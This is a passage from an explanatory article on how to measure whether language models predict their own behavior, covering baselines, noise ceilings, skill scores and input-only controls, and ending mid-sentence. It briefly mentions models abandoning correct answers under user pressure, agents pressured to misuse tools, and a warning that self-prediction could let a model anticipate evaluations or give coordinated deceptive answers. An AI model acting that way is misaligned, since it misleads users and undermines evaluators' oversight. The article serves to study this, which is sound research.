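# Baselines and confounds in measuring how well language models predict their own behavior

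## How a self-prediction test works

A self-prediction test checks whether a language model can correctly say how it would behave, for instance whether it would mislead a customer or abandon a correct answer under pressure. Researchers ask the model what it would do with a given prompt, run the prompt, and count how often the model's predictions match its behavior.

The best-known self-prediction test, whose design later work copies, comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues had earlier asked several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, hypothetical questions. The models predicted their own outputs somewhat well, but did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules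 they would follow.

### One item from start to finish

Binder and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a list of countries. They give a model the object-level prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and the model answers "Togo". This answer is the model's object-level behavior, the ground truth for the prediction. The list is a good test item because it has no correct continuation, so different models will continue it differently and knowledge of geography is not enough to predict the answer.

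The researchers then choose a behavior property, a feature of the output that the model must predict. Here it is the second character, which is "o" for "Togo". In a new conversation, they ask the hypothetical question, which quotes the country prompt and asks what the second character of the model's response would be. The prediction is right only if the model answers "o". Accuracy is the fraction of items the model predicts correctly.

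The new conversation matters because a model carries no memory from one context to the next, so neither answer can influence the other. Psychologists cannot clear a participant's memory between the two steps. In a 2018 study that Binder and colleagues cite as a human parallel, Bostyn and colleagues asked people how they would act in a moral dilemma and confronted them with a real-life version one to two weeks later, when they could still remember what they had said.

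Asking for a property of the output also prevents a model from succeeding by ignoring the hypothetical. If the question were "What would your output be?", a model could answer the inner prompt as usual and be right every time. Asking for the second character requires an additional step. But many outputs share a property. Mongolia and Portugal also have "o" as their second letter, so a correct "o" does not establish that the model's computation arrived at Togo.

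Binder and colleagues also forbid the model to write out any reasoning before it predicts. Otherwise, given the list "Fish, Dog, Panda", a model could write "Lion" and then copy the second letter from its own text. Without writing anything first, it has to choose the animal and extract the letter within a forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers. They guess that the model does this by self-simulation, in which earlier layers compute the output that the inner prompt would have produced and later layers compute that output's property.

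Researchers disagree about whether self-simulation counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that it would involve privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer with the same behavioral data cannot. They reserve introspection in the strong sense for a system that also represents its own internal states as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction between self-modeling and introspection. The choice of definition does not change the number of correct predictions a test counts.

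### The design that later studies copy

Models answer these questions poorly without extra training, so Binder and colleagues finetune them. Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its numerical weights. In self-prediction training, each example pairs a hypothetical question with the answer that matches the model's own measured behavior. For instance, the question about Laos, Peru and Fiji is paired with "o".

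The researchers finetuned GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 such examples per model, using each example once to limit memorization. They generated up to 3,000 prompts for each task and picked 1,000 of them pseudo-randomly. A single prompt can support questions about several properties, which is presumably how six datasets yield so many examples. OpenAI does not disclose the method behind its finetuning service, so the exact procedure is public only for Llama.

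The researchers obtained the ground truth by running each object-level prompt at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next piece of text, and at 0 the model always takes the one with the highest probability. Finetuning can shift a model's behavior, so they scored the finetuned model against its own answers, not the original model's. In a side experiment, they sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 to each of 1,000 prompts and checked whether the predictions matched the distribution of these answers. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time.

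The training examples came from six datasets and the test examples from six others. The test datasets are held-out data, meaning the researchers kept them out of training so that a model could not score by recalling an answer it had already seen. The twelve datasets are grouped by kind of prompt below.

| Kind of prompt | Training datasets | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | Wikipedia sentences | Story sentences |
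| Continue a list | Countries; colors | Animals; English words |
| Choose an option in a dilemma | Wealth-seeking; power-seeking | Short-term reward; survival instinct |
| Answer a multiple-choice exam question | ARC (science questions) | MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) |

Every test dataset has a near relative among the training datasets, which limits how much the word "held-out" can promise.

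The questions cover six kinds of property:

- the first, second or third character of the output
- the first, second or third word
- whether the output starts with a vowel
- whether a numerical output is even or odd
- whether the choice fits a described attitude, such as seeking wealth
- whether the choice falls within a named subset of the options, such as "either A or C"

The even-or-odd question goes with prompts that ask for the next number in a sequence, but neither list of six includes a dataset of number sequences. The wording also differs slightly within the paper. Its illustrations begin "Suppose you were asked the following", while the full prompts in the appendix use the past tense and ask about the response "you gave", as if the model had already answered.

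Binder and colleagues also tried harder properties but left them out of the main evaluation. These included the name of the main character in a story the model would write, the length of a text, the sentiment of a film review, and whether asking "Are you sure?" would make the model change its answer. Most models did no better on these than always giving the most common answer, and when no model can predict a property, there is no advantage to compare. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it means that the paper's averages cover only features of short outputs, mostly ones that depend on the first few characters or words.

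Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) first released the paper as a preprint in October 2024. The later conference version differs mainly in wording and has the same headline accuracies. The preprint's abstract claims more, defining introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and raising the possibility of a model reporting subjective feelings. The conference abstract describes introspection as accessing facts about oneself and limits reliable self-information to "certain domains". The preprint's main text states that training and test share the same properties, while readers of the conference version have to gather this from the appendix. Figures and wording here follow the conference version unless the preprint is named.

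### One answer or a rate over many situations

In this design, "Did you choose the more wealth-seeking option?" concerns the model's choice in one dilemma rather than its character, and it has one right answer. "How often do you abandon a correct answer when a user objects?" concerns a rate of behavior over many situations. Discussions of self-knowledge in models often conflate the two, but a model could easily be accurate on one kind of question and wrong on the other. It could predict every one of its answers when shown the prompts and still report, falsely, that it never gives in. It could also correctly estimate that it gives in about a third of the time without being able to predict on which questions.

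In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) test whether models can predict how often they show a behavior. One of the nine evaluations measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model answers 20 MMLU questions in a subject such as law, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers record the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The model's task is to estimate this share for each subject.

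A predicted rate can be close without being exact, so it needs a different score from a prediction that is either right or wrong. Blandfort and Pawar mainly use the Pearson correlation, written r, between predicted and measured rates across the subjects. It is 1 when the predictions increase linearly with the measurements and 0 when the two have no linear relation. They also report the average size of the error and its average sign, which shows whether a model understates what it does. A model that overestimates every rate by 20 percentage points has a perfect correlation but a large error. A model that gives the same figure for every subject may have a small error, but it provides no information about which subjects are riskier, so the researchers score its correlation as 0. Llama-3.3-70B did this when asked how often it would cave, predicting 0% for every subject.

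Blandfort and Pawar found the clearest evidence that the two targets are separate when they repeated the single-prompt training with 30,000 examples on four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts from held-out categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed much the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a feature of the next response is already present in the forward pass that produces it, so finetuning only has to connect an answer to it, whereas no single pass contains a rate over many situations. They label this an interpretation and propose tests of it, three of which need only the model's answers. One of these checks whether a model does worse when it sees all the items behind a rate at once and states a single figure than when it predicts item by item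 and the researchers average the predictions. The most direct test would search for such rates inside an open model. Even if the interpretation is wrong, a high score on single prompts is no evidence that a model knows its own rates.

### Why anyone would ask the model

Safety evaluators would most like to ask models about rates of behavior. Behavioral tests cover a small fraction of the situations that a deployed model may meet, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that coverage is worst where a model works for a long time, uses tools or deals with several parties. Such tests are expensive to build, and it is hard to measure behavior faithfully with them. If models could report their own tendencies reliably, evaluators could ask about behavior they cannot stage. Binder, Chua and colleagues suggest on their conference poster that people could just ask a model about its beliefs and goals.

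The existing tests are a long way from that. Binder and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that anyone who wants to know what a model does with one of these prompts can just run the prompt. The easy questions are useful because researchers can check the answers. If a model cannot predict its next word on these questions, researchers have no reason to trust its predictions about situations they cannot check. Success on the easy questions would not be enough, because the ability would also have to carry over to cases that are hard to verify. In Binder and colleagues' own trials, the training brought no consistent improvement on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training task. They also warn that the ability could be dangerous, since a model that can predict its own behavior well might infer how evaluators will test it, or give deceptive answers that stay consistent across separate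 copies.

### What "70% correct" can mean

In a hypothetical test, researchers give a model 100 business dilemmas, each with a profitable option and a cautious one, and ask it to predict which it would choose. They then have the model make each choice and find that 70 of its predictions were correct.

The majority-answer baseline is the score someone would get by always predicting the model's most common choice. If the model chose the profitable option in 80 of the 100 dilemmas, a person who had never seen them could score 80 by writing "profitable" every time, so the model's score of 70 is a failure. If its choices split evenly, the same method would score only 50, and 70 looks respectable. If the model's choices involve some chance, even a perfect predictor might reach only 75, a limit called the noise ceiling, and 70 would be close to the best possible score.

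Even with an equal split, the 70 may not reflect self-knowledge. The model might pick the cautious option whenever a dilemma mentions breaking the law. A simple classifier that reads only the text of the dilemmas could learn this rule and also get 70. Singh and colleagues use such input-only predictors to challenge other claims of introspection.

Or perhaps most AI models are cautious about the same dilemmas. In that case, the average of other models' measured choices predicts this model's choices well. Blandfort and Pawar call this average the cross-model mean. They also use a generic-subject control, which replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". If answers to the generic question predict the model's choices just as accurately, the word "you" added nothing to the accuracy.

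The remaining baseline is a second model, which researchers train on a record of the first model's choices and then ask to predict the rest. This comparison, called cross-prediction, is central to Binder and colleagues' argument. If the second model also gets 70 of the 100 dilemmas right, the behavioral record was enough to produce that score. If it gets 55, the first model's 15-point advantage needs another explanation, and privileged access is one possibility.

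## The majority-answer baseline and the noise ceiling

Interpreting a model's accuracy on a self-prediction test requires comparing it with the majority-answer baseline and the noise ceiling. Binder and colleagues count a model as having failed if it does no better than the baseline.

To compute the baseline, researchers sort the test questions into groups, find the model's most common answer in each group, and count the questions on which the model gave that answer:

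B = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / N

N is the total number of questions, k is the number of groups, and m₁ is the number of times the most common answer occurs in the first group, m₂ in the second, and so on.

### How the grouping changes the baseline

The formula doesn't specify how to group the questions, and the choice of groups can make a failure look like a success. Suppose researchers test a model on two datasets of 100 yes-or-no questions each. The correct prediction is "no" for 80 questions in dataset 1 and "yes" for 80 questions in dataset 2. If the researchers pool the datasets, they have 100 of each answer, so B is 50%. If they treat each dataset as its own group, B is (80 + 80) / 200, or 80%.

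A predictor that can only recognize which dataset a question comes from answers "no" throughout dataset 1 and "yes" throughout dataset 2, and is right 80% of the time. It beats the pooled baseline by 30 points but just matches the per-dataset baseline. The per-dataset baseline is the useful comparison, since the predictor cannot distinguish between questions in the same dataset. The pooled baseline would be even more misleading for a predictor with 70% accuracy, which would score 20 points above it but 10 points below the per-dataset baseline.

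Splitting the questions into smaller groups can raise B but never lower it, because the baseline can then use the most common answer in each new group. With one question per group, B is 100% and no predictor can beat it. Small groups also inflate the baseline by chance. If a model answers ten yes-or-no questions by coin flip, its more common answer will cover about 62% of them on average, compared with 51% for 1,000 questions. Sensible groups are therefore large and based on features anyone can see in the question, such as the dataset and the property it asks about.

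In their main text, Binder and colleagues define the baseline as the most common response "for a particular type of question", which could mean either grouping. An appendix to the conference version specifies that they calculate it separately for each model, dataset and property. When GPT-4o predicts second characters on the animal lists, the baseline is GPT-4o's own most common second character on those lists. This is the stricter grouping in the example above, so a model can't beat the baseline just by recognizing that a question is about animals.

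The baseline is also strict because it uses the model's measured answers on the test dataset itself, even when the researchers kept that dataset out of training. The predicting model doesn't have these answers and must work out what its usual answer would be. A score slightly below the baseline is therefore compatible with some knowledge of the model's behavior. Scoring clearly above it requires telling apart questions within a single dataset.

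### The ceiling when behavior is random

When a model's answers involve chance, the best strategy is to predict the most likely answer every time, and this prediction is right as often as that answer occurs. The noise ceiling is the average of these probabilities over all the questions:

C = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / N

Here q₁ is the probability of the model's most likely answer to the first question, and the sum runs over all N questions.

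For the model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, q is 60% for predicting the whole word and 70% for predicting the second character. The ceiling thus depends on the property as well as the model. Properties that merge several outputs tend to be more predictable, but merging also makes the most common answer more common, which raises the baseline.

A predictor can match the model's probabilities exactly and still fall short of this ceiling. If both answer "a" at random 70% of the time and "e" the other 30%, the predictor will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, whereas one that always answers "a" will be right in 70%. Binder and colleagues therefore compare probabilities, rather than measure accuracy, to judge whether a model knows its own distribution of answers. They sort the answers into bins by how probable they are, compare the average predicted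 and actual probabilities in each bin, and average the gaps. For second characters on the animal lists, self-prediction training reduced Llama 70B's average gap from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points.

Researchers rarely know the true probabilities, so they estimate C by running each prompt several times. The obvious estimate, the share of the most frequent answer, is too high for the same reason that small groups inflate the baseline. With two equally likely answers and 20 samples, the more frequent answer will make up about 59% of the samples on average, although no predictor could be right more than half the time. One remedy is to pick the most frequent answer from half of the samples and measure its share in the other half.

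At temperature 0, no randomness should remain, so C should be 100%. In practice, hosted models can still give different answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI's models did at the time of the 2024 experiments. The likely cause is that companies process many customers' requests together in batches, combined with some models' mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. The other requests in a batch can slightly alter the computation, which can change the answer when two continuations are almost equally probable.

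Such near-ties are probably most common on prompts with no correct continuation, such as the animal lists. Those experiments used repeated sampling to try to account for the variation, but the variation still keeps the best possible score somewhat below 100%. The reported accuracies are not corrected for this.

### The ceiling for predicted rates

Blandfort and Pawar score predicted rates by correlation, so they need a different kind of ceiling. Their sycophancy evaluation has only 20 questions per subject. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, the rate measured on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Even predictions that matched every true rate would therefore not correlate perfectly with the measured rates.

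They estimate the best attainable correlation with a parametric bootstrap, a simulation that generates new data from a simple probability model instead of reusing the recorded answers. For each model and evaluation, it works as follows:

1. Take the measured rate for each subject and the number of trials behind it, for example 6 out of 20.
2. Treat that rate as the true probability and simulate 20 new trials. Do this for every subject, and then do it all again to get a second set of simulated rates.
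3. Correlate the two sets across subjects. This correlation is the reliability of the measurement.
4. Repeat the procedure for 300 pairs of sets, average the reliabilities, and take the square root.

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because reliability is the correlation between two noisy measurements, while the ceiling is the correlation between one noisy measurement and the true rates. Let V be the variance of the true rates across subjects and E the variance added by measurement noise. Two independent measurements share only the true rates, so their correlation is V / (V + E). A perfect predictor gives the true rates without noise, so its correlation with one measurement is the square root of V / (V + E). If V and E are equal, the reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling is about 0.71.

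Blandfort and Pawar exclude any combination of model and evaluation with reliability below 0.5, constant rates, or fewer than three usable conditions. This removed 15 of the 108 combinations in their study. In nine of the 15, the model never showed the behavior. For example, PropensityBench puts AI agents under pressure to misuse tools, but GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any condition, so there was no ranking of conditions to predict. The other six combinations had real variation but too much noise. The exclusion rule depends only on measured behavior, so it cannot favor one prediction method over another.

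As described, however, the procedure probably sets the ceiling too high. The measured rates already contain noise, but the simulation treats all of their spread as genuine, so the estimated reliability will be close to (V + E) / (V + 2E) instead of V / (V + E). When V equals E, the estimate is 0.67, but the correct value is 0.5. When the true rates are identical and V is 0, the estimate is still 0.5, which is the cutoff. Some combinations with almost nothing to predict may therefore have stayed in the study. They would lower the average correlation of every method, so they do not explain why one method does better than another.

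Noise does not explain the weak results either. When models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own rates, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.24. The median ratio of correlation to noise ceiling was 0.27.

### The skill score

The skill score combines a predictor's accuracy A with the two reference points:

S = (A − B) / (C − B)

The skill score is 0 for a predictor that only matches the baseline, 1 for the best possible predictor, and negative for one that does worse than always giving the most common answer. In the hypothetical test of business dilemmas, the model that predicted 70 of its 100 choices correctly has a skill of 0.4 if the baseline B is 50% and the ceiling C is 100%. If randomness in the model's behavior lowers C to 75%, the same 70 correct predictions give a skill of 0.8. If B is 80% and C is 100%, the skill is −0.5. The score is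 undefined when B and C are equal, for instance when a model picks the profitable option in every dilemma, because no predictor can then improve on the baseline.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, looks similar:

κ = (A − P) / (1 − P)

P is the agreement expected if the predictor kept its overall mix of answers but assigned them to questions at random. For yes-or-no questions, it is the share of "yes" predictions times the share of "yes" behavior, plus the same product for "no". Kappa therefore compares a predictor with a random guesser that gives the same mix of answers, whereas the skill score compares it with the best constant answer. Kappa also assumes that perfect agreement is possible, so it does not adjust for a noise ceiling.

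A predictor can have a positive kappa but a negative skill, so whether it counts as successful can depend on the measure. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 80 of 100 questions. A predictor answers "yes" to 60, of which 56 are right, and "no" to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Its accuracy is 72%. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, so its kappa is 0.36. The majority-answer baseline is 80%, so its skill is −0.4.

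Both verdicts are correct. The predictor found 16 of the 20 questions on which the model departed from its usual answer, so it clearly has information about the model. But it wrongly predicted a departure so often that always answering "yes" would have been more accurate. P can never exceed B, so kappa is never lower than the skill score when the ceiling is 1. Kappa is also worth reporting when a researcher is looking for any trace of self-knowledge, but the skill score matters more for deciding whether to rely on the predictions.

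### The first results

Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction training raised average accuracy on held-out datasets from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Before training, GPT-4o was slightly above the baseline and the other models were at or below it. Part of the shortfall comes from refusals, which count as wrong predictions.

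These averages hide very large differences between properties. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Property | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5 → 63.2 | 28.4 → 67.3 | 3.5 → 45.6 |
| Third word | 7.4 → 8.8 | 1.6 → 6.2 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Second character | 19.0 → 49.8 | 19.1 → 47.6 | 16.0 → 32.3 |
| Even or odd | 40.4 → 60.7 | 57.7 → 63.2 | 60.4 → 45.9 |
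| Starts with a vowel | 64.3 → 74.4 | 51.2 → 64.0 | 42.0 → 73.9 |
| Fits a described attitude | 78.0 → 86.8 | 60.4 → 72.7 | 38.7 → 62.1 |
| Among the named options | 77.5 → 92.3 | 84.6 → 89.3 | 71.1 → 86.6 |

The last four properties have only two possible answers, so their baseline is at least 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 45.9% on even and odd numbers after training, which is below any possible baseline. Third words have thousands of possible answers and a much lower baseline, but GPT-4o did not beat it even after training. A simple average of accuracies counts a point gained on either kind of property equally, and it depends heavily on the mix of properties. The seven rows for GPT-4o average 62.3% after training, well above the headline figure of 49.4%, so the headline figure must give more weight to hard properties.

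The same problem affects a pattern that Binder and colleagues connect with self-simulation. After training, GPT-4o predicted the first character of its output with 58.4% accuracy, the second with 49.3% and the third with 38.7%. For the first three words, accuracy was 61.6%, 15.1% and 8.6%. They suggest that later characters and words are harder to simulate. But later words also vary more from one output to the next, so guessing the most common one also works less often. A fall in skill would support their explanation better than a fall in accuracy.

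Their charts mark the baselines with stars but don't give the values, so exact skill scores can't be calculated. GPT-4o's score can be roughly estimated because its untrained accuracy of 32.6% was just above the baseline. If the baseline stayed at about that level after training and C is 1, the trained model's skill was about 0.25. The baselines for Llama and GPT-3.5 can't be estimated this way because their untrained scores were below baseline by unstated amounts.

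### Properties that failed to beat the baseline

Most models failed to predict the name of a story's main character, the length of a text or the sentiment of a film review, all of which depend on long outputs. Binder and colleagues suggest in the preprint that a model probably cannot simulate such outputs in one forward pass.

A high baseline could also explain the failure on at least some of these questions. In one example, the prompt asks for a short paragraph on photosynthesis, and the model must predict whether it would write 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more than 20. Almost any paragraph on photosynthesis has more than 20 words. If most of the prompts were like this, B would be close to 100%, and even a model with excellent self-knowledge could hardly beat it. Questions about story names could have the same problem if a model kept using the same name. A reader needs both the accuracy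 and the baseline to tell whether a property is unpredictable or too predictable, and a report that says only that the model failed includes neither number.

The preprint's list of failures includes predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?". Elsewhere in the paper, however, Llama 70B predicts this with 74.5% accuracy after training, against a baseline of 50%, for a skill of 0.49. The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because the list covers earlier experiments in which most models, not necessarily all, failed, but this property does not belong with the ones that no model could predict.

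### The 2026 replication

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the single-prompt training on four newer models and reported a baseline for each. They ran each trained model on the same hosting service as its untrained version, so a change of host cannot explain the gains.

The skill scores below follow from their accuracies if C is 1. The last column shows the baseline after training that would leave the skill score unchanged.

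| Model | Baseline | Accuracy before → after | Skill before → after | Baseline that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.05 → 0.54 | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | −0.15 → 0.48 | 74% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.23 → 0.42 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.39 → 0.54 | 53% |

Llama and Qwen began near or below the baseline, as the 2024 models had, but improved greatly with training. Gemma and DeepSeek were well above it without any training, and DeepSeek's untrained skill of 0.39 is almost as high as Gemma's after training. So the older finding that untrained models do about as well as always guessing the most common answer does not hold for all newer models. However, the two studies used different questions, which makes a direct comparison risky. The starting point also matters, since DeepSeek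 had the smallest gain in accuracy but finished with the same skill as Llama.

Setting C to 1 probably makes the trained models look slightly worse than they are. Blandfort and Pawar obtained the correct answers by sampling each model, and any randomness in those samples lowers the ceiling. If C were 0.95, Llama's skill after training would be 0.59 instead of 0.54.

How the questions are grouped could matter more. Blandfort and Pawar call their figure a majority-class baseline, which could mean either a baseline for a single pooled group or an average over separate groups. If they pooled different kinds of question, part of the skill in the table comes from recognizing the kind of question, like the 30-point gain in the two-dataset example. If a finer grouping raised Llama's baseline to 60% both before and after training, its skill would still improve, from −0.36 to 0.34, but the final level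 would be much less impressive.

Finetuning can change a model's behavior, so a fair comparison also needs a new baseline after training. When Binder and colleagues plot untrained and trained models side by side, they compute a separate baseline for each, because the untrained model is predicting its own behavior, not the trained model's.

Blandfort and Pawar give a single baseline for each before-and-after pair. They may have scored both versions of a model against the original model's answers. In that case the baseline is correct for both, but the score after training measures how well the new model predicts the old one. Or they may have scored the trained model against its own new answers, in which case they should have recomputed the baseline from those answers. If training made the model's answers more uniform, the true baseline would be higher than the printed one, and the skill after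 training would be overstated.

The last column of the table gives the rise in each model's baseline that would cancel its gain. This is 29 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen, so an outdated baseline alone is unlikely to explain their gains. For Gemma and DeepSeek it is only about 15 points, so the evidence that training improved their predictions is considerably weaker.

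## Predictors that use only the question

The majority-answer baseline uses only a question's type. A predictor can often beat it by using the prompt, which a hypothetical question normally quotes in full. As Binder and colleagues point out, many models can work out that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6. A model can therefore predict this digit of its own answer correctly by multiplying, without knowing anything about itself.

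Exam questions create the same problem on a larger scale. The ARC and MMLU prompts have correct answers, and a typical property is whether the model's choice is in a named subset of the options. Capable models usually choose the correct option, so a predictor can be right about almost any of them by solving the question and checking whether the answer is in the subset. GPT-4o's 92.3% accuracy on this property, its best result after training, is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems.

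### Classifiers that read only the input

Singh and colleagues measured how well the input alone predicts the answer in experiments where models predict facts about their own activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. In one such experiment, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B process short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They reduced each sentence's activations to a single number and labelled the sentence according to which of two bins the number fell into. In a separate run, they put up to 499 labelled sentences in the model's prompt and asked it to label new ones, which it did considerably better than chance. They took this as evidence of introspection, since the labels came from the model's activations.

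In one version, the number came from a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to separate wrongdoing from harmless actions. The model could therefore have learned the labels from the meaning of the sentences. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the wrong-or-harmless labels before training the probe. The new probe's output was still an exact function of the activations, so a model that could read its activations could in principle predict it. But the labels no longer matched any obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell to near the majority-answer baseline. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B-1M gave similar results.

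In another version, the number came from the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. Nobody knows in advance what meaning, if any, such labels track. Singh and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the labels from the input embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each piece of text before its first layer runs. They averaged the vectors over each sentence, which discards the word order. With 100 to 400 training sentences, these probes were at least as accurate as the model was with the same number of examples.

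Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the true and false answers appeared in the model's internal states, sorted these strengths into three classes, and had the model predict the class. Singh and colleagues gave their probes only the embeddings of two names from the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent.

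| Predictor | Llama 3-70B, true answer | Llama 3-70B, false answer | Gemma 3-27B, true answer | Gemma 3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Probe on "France" and "Rome" | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Probe on "Paris" and "Rome" | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The probes had an advantage because they learned from 450 examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt. The result shows that the two names contain enough information to reach these scores, but not that a predictor could extract it from 30 examples.

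All these labels are internal quantities, so the experiments do not show that models predict their own behavior from the input alone. To apply the method to behavior, researchers could train a small text classifier on the prompts and measured answers from self-prediction training, then score it on the held-out datasets. If the classifier did as well as the model, the model's accuracy would not be evidence of privileged access.

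If the classifier did worse, the conclusion would be less clear. At temperature 0, a model's output is a fixed function of the prompt, apart from small variations in hosting, so a copy of the model could always predict it from the input alone. A crude probe that succeeds shows that the task is easy to solve from the input, but one that fails may just be too crude. The shuffling control has a similar limit, since a model may be able to read some directions in its activations but not an arbitrary one. Singh and colleagues accordingly claim only that the original results do not require privileged access.

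Binder and colleagues argue that a capable second model trained on the same examples would also learn any simple rule, such as always repeating the last item of a list.

### Surface cues to difficulty

A model and a text classifier can predict the model's behavior with the same accuracy but be right about different questions. In that case, the model has information that the classifier lacks, but comparing their accuracy will not reveal it. Researchers can look for this information by checking whether the model's predictions still help to predict its behavior after controlling for the surface features of each question.

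*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) applied this approach to whether models know which questions they will answer correctly. Binder and colleagues consider this a variant of self-prediction, although whether an answer is correct depends on the truth as well as on the model's output. Surface cues are a confound here because some questions look hard to anyone.

Ackerman's delegation game tests a model's self-knowledge through its decisions rather than its confidence ratings. The model first answers every question in a set, to establish which ones it gets right. In the game, its prompt includes a record of 50 other questions that shows how often a simulated teammate was right. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. If the model can predict which questions it would get wrong, it should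 delegate those. Ackerman tested 17 models on science questions from the benchmark GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form.

To account for surface cues, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third quantity explains. Let d stand for delegating, w for having been wrong the first time, and l for question length. With r for the ordinary correlations, the partial correlation is:

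(r_dw − r_dl × r_wl) / √((1 − r_dl²) × (1 − r_wl²))

Suppose delegating and being wrong have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with question length. The partial correlation between delegating and being wrong, controlling for length, is then (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, so question length explains half of the correlation that looked like self-knowledge.

Ackerman controlled simultaneously for question length, the share of non-alphabetic characters, and each dataset's labels, such as subject and human-rated difficulty. For models whose answer probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

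With these controls, the highest partial correlation between answering correctly and choosing to answer was 0.3, and few models showed a significant effect on all four question sets. Correctness is a rough measure of confidence because models can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead measured confidence by how widely a model's probabilities were spread over the multiple-choice options, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Most of the models whose probabilities are available therefore seem to have some information about their own uncertainty that the listed cues do not provide.

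The cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' actual uncertainty did. But nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, because they were associated with better performance. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these. They seem to have responded to what looks difficult in general rather than what was difficult for them.

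Plain confidence ratings were even more closely related to the surface cues than the choices in the game were, and in most cases they were less closely related to the model's uncertainty. A hypothetical question is more like a confidence rating than like the game, so self-prediction tests are probably at least as exposed to this confound.

The controls cover only cues that a researcher has thought of. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, notes that controlling for a cue not yet identified could lower the correlations further. Ackerman adds that developers may have trained some models to recognize the kinds of question they often get wrong. Such a model could delegate well from memory, without any signal about the particular question.

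### When answering the prompt is enough

Binder and colleagues ask for a property of the output so that a model cannot succeed just by answering the inner prompt, but this does not work for every property they use. If a model is asked for the first word of its response and answers the inner prompt instead, its first word will still be the correct prediction. When the whole output is one word, such as "Togo", the prediction and the output are identical. Part of GPT-4o's gain on first words after training may therefore come from learning to ignore the question about its response.

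The shortcut isn't perfectly reliable, because the text around a prompt can change a model's answer. When models in the delegation game chose to answer a question, their answer differed from the original one nearly 30% of the time.

The shortcut fails in another of Ackerman's tests, the Second Chance Game. Ackerman shows a model a question it has answered before, tells it that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The model cannot see its previous answer, and answering as usual would repeat it, so the model must work out what it would normally say and avoid that.

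Some answers will change just because the wording is different. Ackerman therefore subtracts the rate at which answers change after a neutral message, which tells the model that its response was lost and asks it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often than this baseline rate, but even the best made only about half the extra changes that perfect self-knowledge would produce.

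A model could also succeed by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its answers noisier. Ackerman tested for each strategy, for instance by checking whether the new answer tended to be the model's original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both multiple-choice sets more often than any of the three strategies could explain.

### Predicting the answer that follows reasoning

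A model's immediate answer is a useful comparison when the behavior being predicted can differ from it, for example when the model will reason at length before deciding. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items in four tasks.

One task uses 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept those on which three other judgments diverged strongly, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast as judges. They then obtained three pairs of probabilities for the two options from the model under test:

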